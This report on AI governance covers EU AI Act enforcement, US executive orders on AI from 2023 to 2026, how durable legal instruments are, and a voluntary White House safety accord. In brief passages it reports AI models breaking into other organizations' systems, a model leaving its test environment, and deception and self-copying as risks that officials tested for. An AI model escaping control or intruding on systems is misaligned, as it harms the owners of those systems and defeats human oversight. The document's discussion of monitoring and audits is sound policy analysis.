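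Inspectors could investigate such things by visiting a company and questioning its employees. According to Mondaq, the Omnibus allows the Office to do both for AI systems it directly supervises, but Articles 91 to 93 do not give it these powers over model providers. For models, it must rely on documents, access to the model and its hosting infrastructure, and people who come forward. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which may be its best way to learn that a company's official answer is false.

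Three organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the organizations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to verify claims about compute, test results and similar matters. The signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

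Before August the Commission said it had put in place the structures and skills to use its powers, and in October Virkkunen said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Commission can point to the scientific panel, the test environments and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

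The Commission is mostly right about its legal powers, apart from the missing inspections and the odd wording of Article 93, but its case on capacity is weaker. The Office can probably examine one or two suspicious models closely, and the threat of a large fine for a false answer gives every company some reason to be honest. But the strength of that threat depends on how likely companies are to be caught, and a safety team of about 40 people cannot routinely check the claims of more than 30 developers.

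### Pressure from Washington

Large fines would fall mainly on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that target American companies. If he carried out the threat, tariffs imposed in response to a €600 million fine could cost European exporters more than the fine cost the provider. Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it.

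The New York Times reported that by late September 2026 von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow, according to Uuk. It also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. These fears arise partly within Europe, so American pressure cannot explain all the delay.

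There is little direct evidence that Washington has changed a decision about a model provider. The Commission has continued to act against American technology companies under other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under its digital competition rules, as etailment reports. But officials who expect retaliation might accept a company's promises instead of fining it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether their reasons were legal or diplomatic.

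### What injured people would have gained

A fine punishes the provider but does not compensate people harmed by its model. They usually have to sue for compensation, and it can be very hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make this easier. Claimants would still have had to establish fault under national law, but the directive would have helped them with evidence and with proving that the fault caused the harm.

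An applicant might believe that a hiring tool rejected her because of her ethnic origin. If she made a plausible case and had tried to get the evidence herself, a court could have ordered the tool's provider or the employer to disclose relevant records. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If she then showed that the breach had probably influenced the tool's output and that the output had harmed her, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The company could have tried to disprove either presumption.

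The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so it would have helped her less against the developer of the general-purpose model inside the tool. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers products, including AI and other software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. But it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate the applicant for losing a job through discrimination. Voss argues that the Commission has neglected AI liability since the start of its term, and other members of the Parliament have proposed new liability provisions to address gaps in the AI Act.

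## How orders, rules, statutes and treaties are made and undone

A rule is durable if legally undoing it takes many steps and the consent of several bodies. A US president can cancel an executive order alone, in a day. Both chambers of Congress must vote to repeal a federal statute, and then the president must sign the repeal or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. By this measure, the AI Act is durable, unlike most US federal policy on AI models.

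A durable rule, such as a statute, may still have little effect if officials stop enforcing it or companies ignore it, even though its text stays the same. An executive order is easy to revoke, but it can be effective while it is in force if agencies carry it out fully.

### What an executive order must rest on

The leading case on the limits of executive orders is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself".

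Neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to seize the steel mills. Two statutes let the government seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Congress had also considered authorizing emergency seizures in 1947 and decided against it. The government argued that a president has inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe, but Justice Black replied that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress "in both good and bad times".

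Courts now mostly follow a separate opinion in the same case by Justice Robert Jackson. Richards sets out its three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends largely on circumstances. In 1915 the Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land, partly because Congress had accepted at least 252 earlier orders of that kind.
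- If the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". The order survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure here.

An order that tells federal officials how to test or use AI usually has a fairly secure legal basis. An order that required companies to get a license before releasing a model would be much easier to challenge in court, because Congress has passed no law that expressly provides for such a license. The president would have to rely on an older statute for the authority.

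The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and in 2025 President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act did not authorize them (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). The Act does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had read it as authorizing them. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to delegate decisions of vast economic or political significance. A licensing scheme for AI based on a vaguely worded emergency law would invite the same objection.

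Importers had already paid an estimated $200 billion or more in tariffs by the time the Court ruled, and the ruling may not end the policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs, so a president who loses in court can sometimes try again on a different legal basis.

### How a president revokes an order

An executive order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or Congress or a president changes it. But Richards explains that a new president can normally revoke an order immediately and without consulting the other branches. The statute that makes agencies follow set procedures does not apply to the president. A 1962 order requires the White House budget office and the attorney general to review drafts, but it sets no penalty for skipping the review, and presidents have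 sometimes skipped it.

In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Each time the presidency changed parties, the new president reversed the rule without needing a vote in Congress.

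Congress can also cancel an order that relies on powers it has delegated. It rarely does, because a president who likes the order can veto the bill, and one who dislikes the order can revoke it without Congress. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of orders. Congress can more easily refuse to fund an order, as it did for years with a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for in 1943.

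Congress has also written a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia into statute, so a president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the statute's procedure. Congress could protect US AI policy in the same way, but it has done so for relatively little of it. Trump has mostly governed by order, even though his party controlled both chambers of Congress. He signed 292 orders between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), more than Obama or George W. Bush issued in two full terms.

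### Why agency rules are harder to repeal

How easily a new president can change a policy depends on whether it is an order, a policy statement or an agency rule, according to FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, which summarizes work by the Congressional Research Service. Agencies can usually withdraw policy statements quickly, but rules take longer.

To make a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them, and then publishes the final text with its reasons. To repeal the rule, it must follow the same procedure, and people harmed by the repeal can sue.

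The Supreme Court set the standard for repealing agency rules in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. Under President Ronald Reagan, the responsible agency dropped the requirement, arguing that most carmakers would choose automatic belts and that drivers would detach them. The Court accepted that a new administration may change policy, but it rejected the repeal because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. A president can revoke an executive order without giving such an explanation.

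The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress pass a resolution canceling an agency's rule for a limited time after the rule is issued, and a minority in the Senate cannot block the vote by prolonging debate. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it by statute. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' work, so the Act matters most after an election, when Congress and a new president can cancel rules that the outgoing administration finished in its last months. Congress used the Act successfully once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018.

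An agency can make rules only within the powers that a statute gives it, so a binding federal rule for model developers would need a basis in a law passed by Congress.

### Statutes, EU regulations and treaties

Most federal bills, including most bills to repeal a statute, also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. This requirement makes statutes harder to repeal, and it is one reason Congress has not passed a general law on AI models.

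EU regulations are similarly hard to remove. The Commission must normally propose the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to it. Approval in the Council generally takes 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither a single government nor a new Commission can therefore repeal the AI Act on its own. But the three institutions can act quickly when they agree. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and by July 2026 the EU had postponed the Act's main high-risk duties.

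In US law, a treaty can be harder to join than to leave. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but it does not specify who may end one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had that power. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties without a Senate vote. They also make many executive agreements with other countries, which are binding internationally but do not go to the Senate as treaties.

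| Instrument | Who makes it | How it ends | Can one person or body end it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's request | The company withdraws | Yes, the company |
| Executive order | The president, using a power from the Constitution or a statute | A president signs a new order, Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down | Yes, the president |
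| Agency rule | An agency, after public comment | The agency repeats the process and gives reasons, or Congress and the president cancel it | Not quickly: the agency must follow the procedure and defend its reasons |
| Federal statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The same bodies repeal it, or a court strikes it down | No, apart from the courts |
| EU regulation | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | The same bodies repeal it, or the Court of Justice annuls it | No, apart from the Court |
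| Treaty, for the United States | The president, with two-thirds of the senators present | The president gives notice under the treaty's terms | In practice, usually the president |

A statute can include an end date, and a treaty can delay a country's withdrawal. These terms may matter more than the type of instrument.

### How long orders and statutes last

Most executive orders survive, mainly because most are routine. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) counted 4,244 orders from Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them, or 12 percent. Other counts are higher. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how Congress and the public restrain presidents, reports that presidents later changed half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31 percent and amending 21 percent, with some overlap. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive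 Action that Lasts* counts roughly 1,600 revocations among some 6,500 orders issued since 1937, or about a quarter.

The counts differ partly because Good Authority includes only reversals by later presidents. Unusual events also distort the counts. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of which had long since served their purpose. Good Authority's count cannot include most of these, since no president in it reversed more than 64.

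None of these percentages is a good estimate of the risk to a controversial AI order. Good Authority found that only 5 percent of reversals came in a president's first 30 days and that a change of party made little difference to the overall reversal rate. But on his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other directives, including the 2023 order on AI.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examines why presidents revoke executive orders. It covers orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and uses survival analysis to estimate an order's chance of revocation in each year, given that it had lasted until then. Foster's summary of the results, in *Persistent unilateral action*, reports that orders last longer if later presidents share the signing president's views and if the orders have a strong basis in statute. Orders issued when the other party controlled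 Congress also last longer, perhaps because presidents write more moderate orders when they expect opposition.

Lowande and Poznansky found errors in the data behind these findings, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. After correcting them, they could make most of the main effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which factors they controlled for. The most reliable finding, and the least surprising, was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

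Lowande and Poznansky find that presidents are less likely to revoke orders whose effects are hard to reverse, such as those that reserve public land or transfer government property. They don't count orders that only set up task forces and advisory bodies as hard to reverse. The June 2026 order on AI mostly requires officials to design frameworks and carry out tasks, so a later president would face few physical or financial obstacles to canceling it.

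Research on statutes usually measures amendment rather than repeal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines how long significant federal laws kept their original form. It found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified coalitions, which could entrench the policies they wanted. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the chance of amendment.

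On this evidence, a bipartisan AI law might need changing sooner than one that a single party passed. Whyman's (2016) dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability*, suggests the opposite. Whyman traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 and found that the most durable ones had followed lengthy deliberation. Whyman argues that compromise and varied sources of information also make provisions more durable. Both findings may be true, because Congress can amend one part of a compromise law early and leave most of its provisions alone, and an amendment can also strengthen a law.

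The difference between the revocation rate for orders and the amendment rate for statutes should not be treated as the effect of legal form. Foster also argues that groups politically strong enough to get a statute through Congress can usually defend it later, while weaker groups have to settle for an order and may then be too weak to save it. Statutes would therefore outlast orders even if the two were equally easy to repeal. Foster does not deny that statutes are legally harder to undo, but the argument suggests that an AI law with few committed supporters could be less durable than it looks.

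Foster also shows that people who benefit from a weak instrument can become its defenders. Under Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal cannabis law against people who complied with state legalization. A legal industry grew up in those states. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, canceled the instructions in January 2018, but two years later enforcement had not visibly resumed, even though Congress had never repealed the federal ban.

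### Statutes that stop working without repeal

The TikTok law is a harder test of the idea that statutes last. Congress passed it by large majorities in April 2024, and Biden signed it. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's US business. After that, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy penalties for carrying the app. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

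Trump took office on 20 January and suspended enforcement by executive order. *Discussing President Trump's First Batch of Executive Orders* (Wittes, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) covers this order. He renewed the suspension several times that year. In Jackson's terms, a president who suspends a law that Congress has just passed acts where presidential power is weakest. But a court can rule only if someone with a legal right to sue brings a case, and the companies that might have paid penalties had no reason to object. *Between Two Fires* notes that this requirement makes executive orders in general hard to challenge.

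The law still mattered. It remained in force while Trump negotiated, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the US business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. App stores also had to rely on the attorney general's written assurances that they would not face penalties. A president could have enforced the law without asking Congress to pass it again, whereas a president cannot enforce an executive order that a predecessor has revoked.

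Congress can stop a statute from working by withholding money. Federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun, for example after a felony conviction, apply to have it restored. From 1992, Congress's annual spending laws barred the responsible bureau from using its funds to process individuals' applications. The right to apply stayed in the statute, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that judges could not grant an application that the bureau had not acted on. A statute that required CAISI to test every frontier model would have the same weakness if Congress did not fund the testing.

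A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. The ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to block renewal, rather than win the repeal vote needed to end an ordinary statute.

### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how an exit clause can delay a country's withdrawal. Obama joined the agreement in 2016 as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty. No country could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal then took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election.

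Biden moved to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later. When Trump returned in January 2025, the three-year waiting period for giving notice of withdrawal had already passed. He gave notice within a week, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

The exit clause delayed the first withdrawal by more than three years and the second by only one, but a president could still withdraw. The agreement stayed in force for almost every other country, so an international agreement can last even when one member repeatedly leaves.

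Requiring Senate approval would have made it harder to join and perhaps to rejoin, but might not have prevented either withdrawal. Congress has restricted withdrawal from NATO more directly, through a December 2023 statute that bars the president from leaving without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has yet ruled on whether that restriction is constitutional.

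### The case for rules that are easy to change

Making a rule durable helps only if the rule is worth keeping. Lawmakers who regulate a new technology know less about it than they will a few years later, and they may choose the wrong thing to measure. The AI Act's compute threshold, for example, is already becoming outdated. If a statute fixed such a number and provided no quick way to change it, companies might have to follow it long after most experts had stopped considering it useful.

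Foster observes that government by order can still be responsive to voters, as long as each new president is free to reverse the last one's orders. If a policy survives an elected president's opposition, the reason may be what the public has learned about it or the power of the companies that profit from it.

These arguments are weaker for AI rules that guard against irreversible harm. If a rule wrongly delays the release of a model's parameters, the developer can still publish them after the government corrects its mistake. But if a president revokes a sound rule and a developer then publishes a dangerous model's parameters, restoring the rule will not recover the copies people have already downloaded. Frequent reversals also discourage investment in compliance, since a company that expects a duty to end in two years has little reason to hire a team of testers to meet it.

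Easy revocation is also a poor way to correct mistakes, because a president can cancel a rule that works as easily as one that doesn't. The procedure for agency rules is better suited to this because it allows change but requires the agency to hear objections and explain itself to a court. Lawmakers can put the basic duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities, in a statute and leave the technical thresholds to an agency under this procedure. The AI Act already works partly like this. The Commission can change the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but it cannot remove the duty to assess systemic risk. But a Commission under political pressure could raise the threshold so high that few models had that duty.

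## US executive orders on AI since 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on the most powerful AI models they were training. President Trump ended this requirement when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later, and his orders put no comparable duty on developers. In June 2026 he invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and in September he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord on safety controls and outside audits.

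### What Order 14110 required of developers

Most of Order 14110's 36 pages in the Federal Register gave tasks to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also applied to companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Anyone who willfully ignores such a demand can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

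The duty applied to companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from using these abilities.

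A company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. The order therefore set thresholds in computing operations, to apply until the Commerce Department chose better ones:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as the strings of letters that describe DNA or proteins;
- for a computing cluster in a single data center, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

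The general threshold was ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A model with one trillion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (10^12) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the European threshold but below the American one. The American rule was stricter for biological models. Training the protein model ESM3 took less compute than the EU threshold for systemic risk, but about ten times the order's biological threshold.

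The cluster threshold gave officials a way to learn about large training runs in advance. The owner of a cluster that met the threshold had to report its location and computing power. A cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to meet the threshold, based on the speed the European Commission assumes for that chip. Running at full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days.

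Model developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and held the model's parameters and how they secured those parameters. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done about any problems. Until the standards institute NIST issued guidance on such tests, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's potential to copy itself.

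A company that trained a model above the threshold and kept it in-house had the same duty as one that sold access, so the order avoided the question of whether the rules cover unreleased models, which divides lawyers in Europe. However, the order required much less of companies than the AI Act does. Developers had to tell the government about their tests, but no result counted as a failure, and the section gave officials no power to delay or stop a model.

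The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for this requirement. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### What ended and what survived

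The revocation ended Order 14110's instructions to agencies but did not automatically undo what they had already done under it. The Biden administration said agencies had met nearly all the order's deadlines by the end of 2024, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Some related measures had never depended on the order.

| Measure | What it rested on | What happened under Trump |
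|---|---|---|
| Reporting by model developers | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended, with the permanent rule still a proposal |
| Guidance on federal use of AI | A 2020 statute and Order 14110 | The White House budget office replaced it in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision | Survived, as CAISI |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' consent | Survived |
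| Worldwide limits on exports of AI chips | A 2018 export-control statute | The Commerce Department dropped them in May 2025 |

The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of companies in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump took office. The proposal was not binding, so the new administration could leave it unfinished. A final rule would have been harder to remove. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the Act to demand the same information, provided Congress keeps renewing it.

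**Guidance for agencies.** Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum in March 2024 on how agencies should use AI and another that October on how they should buy it. In January 2025, lawyers at the firm Wiley considered the future of both uncertain. The office could not easily drop all guidance, because a 2020 statute requires it to advise agencies on AI. The memoranda that replaced them in April 2025 push agencies to adopt AI faster, but still require them to have a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI uses, and test AI before using it for decisions with a high impact on people.

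The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Order 14110 and set it up inside NIST. The order did not mention the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned it toward national security and the interests of American companies. He could do this by announcement because the institute had no founding statute. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 then gave CAISI a leading role in testing the most advanced models for security risks. CAISI survived because the new administration wanted such tests too.

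In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not depend on Executive Order 14110, and neither side ended them after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using.

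A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could export to most countries. It also covered exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Most of the rule was to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Older restrictions on selling advanced chips to China remained.

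Legal form explains only part of this pattern. The chip rule was a finished agency rule based on a statute, but four months later it had no practical effect. The institute had one of the weakest legal foundations in the table, but it is still testing models. The administration kept what it found useful. When it disliked a finished rule, it could stop enforcement immediately and leave the formal repeal for later, much as Trump did with the TikTok law.

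### Orders that outlasted a president

Trump issued two executive orders on AI in his first term, and Biden kept both. The February 2019 order concerned American leadership in AI, and the December 2020 order concerned "trustworthy" AI in the federal government. According to Wiley, the orders directed NIST to lead work on technical standards and the budget office to look for ways to remove barriers to AI. They assigned tasks to agencies without imposing duties on companies, and neither party had much reason to oppose them. Congress also put related requirements into law, including the inventories of federal AI uses.

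Biden's Order 14110 also used a third order from Trump's first term as part of the basis for the proposed reports on foreign customers. Trump had signed that order, about foreign hackers who rent American cloud computers, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office.

Wiley notes that Trump's revocations in January 2025 left two orders from Biden's last weeks intact, one on sites and power for AI data centers and one on cybersecurity. Trump amended the cybersecurity order that June and revoked the data center order in July.

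### Order 14179

Trump signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, three days after the revocation of Order 14110. It required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the earlier order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". It gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda and the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI plan.

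In Order 14365 of December 2025, which mainly concerns state laws, Trump wrote that under Order 14179 he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". He had actually made that revocation in an earlier order, on 20 January 2025.

Executive Order 14179 required nothing from developers. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy, so it affects only developers that sell to the government.

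### The order of June 2026

The administration addressed dangerous models again in 2026 because of hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology firms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic added another 150 organizations to the group on 2 June, the day Trump signed Order 14409.

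The order, in the Federal Register, takes up three pages. Its section on new models sets out a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
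4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give the model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public might not get it until much later. Thirty days is the upper limit, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework.

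Unlike a compute threshold, the classified test measures an ability directly, and developers cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. But a company cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot judge whether the agency has set the standard too high or too low. The test is also narrow. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although Order 14110 had listed biological weapons and loss of human control alongside cyberattacks.

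According to PPC Land (2026), Biden's and Trump's orders follow the same logic, since both let the government look at powerful models before the public can use them. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself instead of reading the company's own test results. But it lets developers decline at every step, whereas Biden's order made reporting compulsory.

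The order's clause against mandatory licensing also rules out compulsory preclearance and permits, which protects developers from officials who might try to turn the framework into a license. The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licensing requirement or limit what the government does under other laws. The libertarian Cato Institute points out that the administration has already used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, with an effect close to a market ban.

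Other parts of the order concern defense against hackers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritize the security of military and other sensitive networks. The Treasury had the same deadline for setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

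### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order, which Politico published on 22 May, was more demanding, giving the government access for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed the signing after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that companies had argued the longer period would slow their releases. Trump signed the order on 2 June with the period cut to 30 days.

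The companies objected to a period that nobody could have forced them to accept. They may have expected refusing to be difficult in practice, especially for those that sell to the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

The episode shows that US policy can change quickly without an election. The same president ended compulsory reporting in January 2025, prepared 16 months later to ask for 90 days of access, and within two weeks settled for 30 days. Lobbying also weakens bills in Congress, but their sponsors usually have to defend the changes in committee or on the floor. In this case, the public learned of the 90-day period only because someone leaked the draft.

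### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, concerns were no longer limited to hackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developing new models more slowly until safeguards caught up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

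On 29 September Trump met technology leaders at the White House and signed a one-page document with Amodei, Musk of SpaceX, and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended but did not sign.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

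1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

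In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, the first layer should detect that a model has left its test environment. The second should discover beforehand if the detector is broken, and the third, an audit, should catch what the company's own team has missed. The fourth applies if managers know of the fault and do nothing. The auditor examines the company's controls as well as the model, while the EU's Code of Practice mostly leaves the review of those controls to the company's judgment.

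The accord has far less detail than the Code. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited by Nautilus, observes that the accord leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The accord also omits the slower pace of development that Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

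Trump signed Order 14434 on the same day. It does not mention the accord, and it requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text. For now, both terms have the same definition, which comes from a statute that Congress passed over Trump's veto at the end of his first term. Biden's Order 14110 also used that definition.

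Arnold & Porter conclude that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. The only step in it that may matter legally was giving the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under existing laws. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that even without one, federal documents may start to use different terms from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs.

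### Can anyone enforce the accord?

When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The accord includes no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance.

Existing law may be a partial substitute. The main route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC can argue that the promise deceived the public, as Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Arnold & Porter add that private parties might sue on similar grounds. The Securities and Exchange Commission might also act if a publicly traded company misled investors about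 its compliance.

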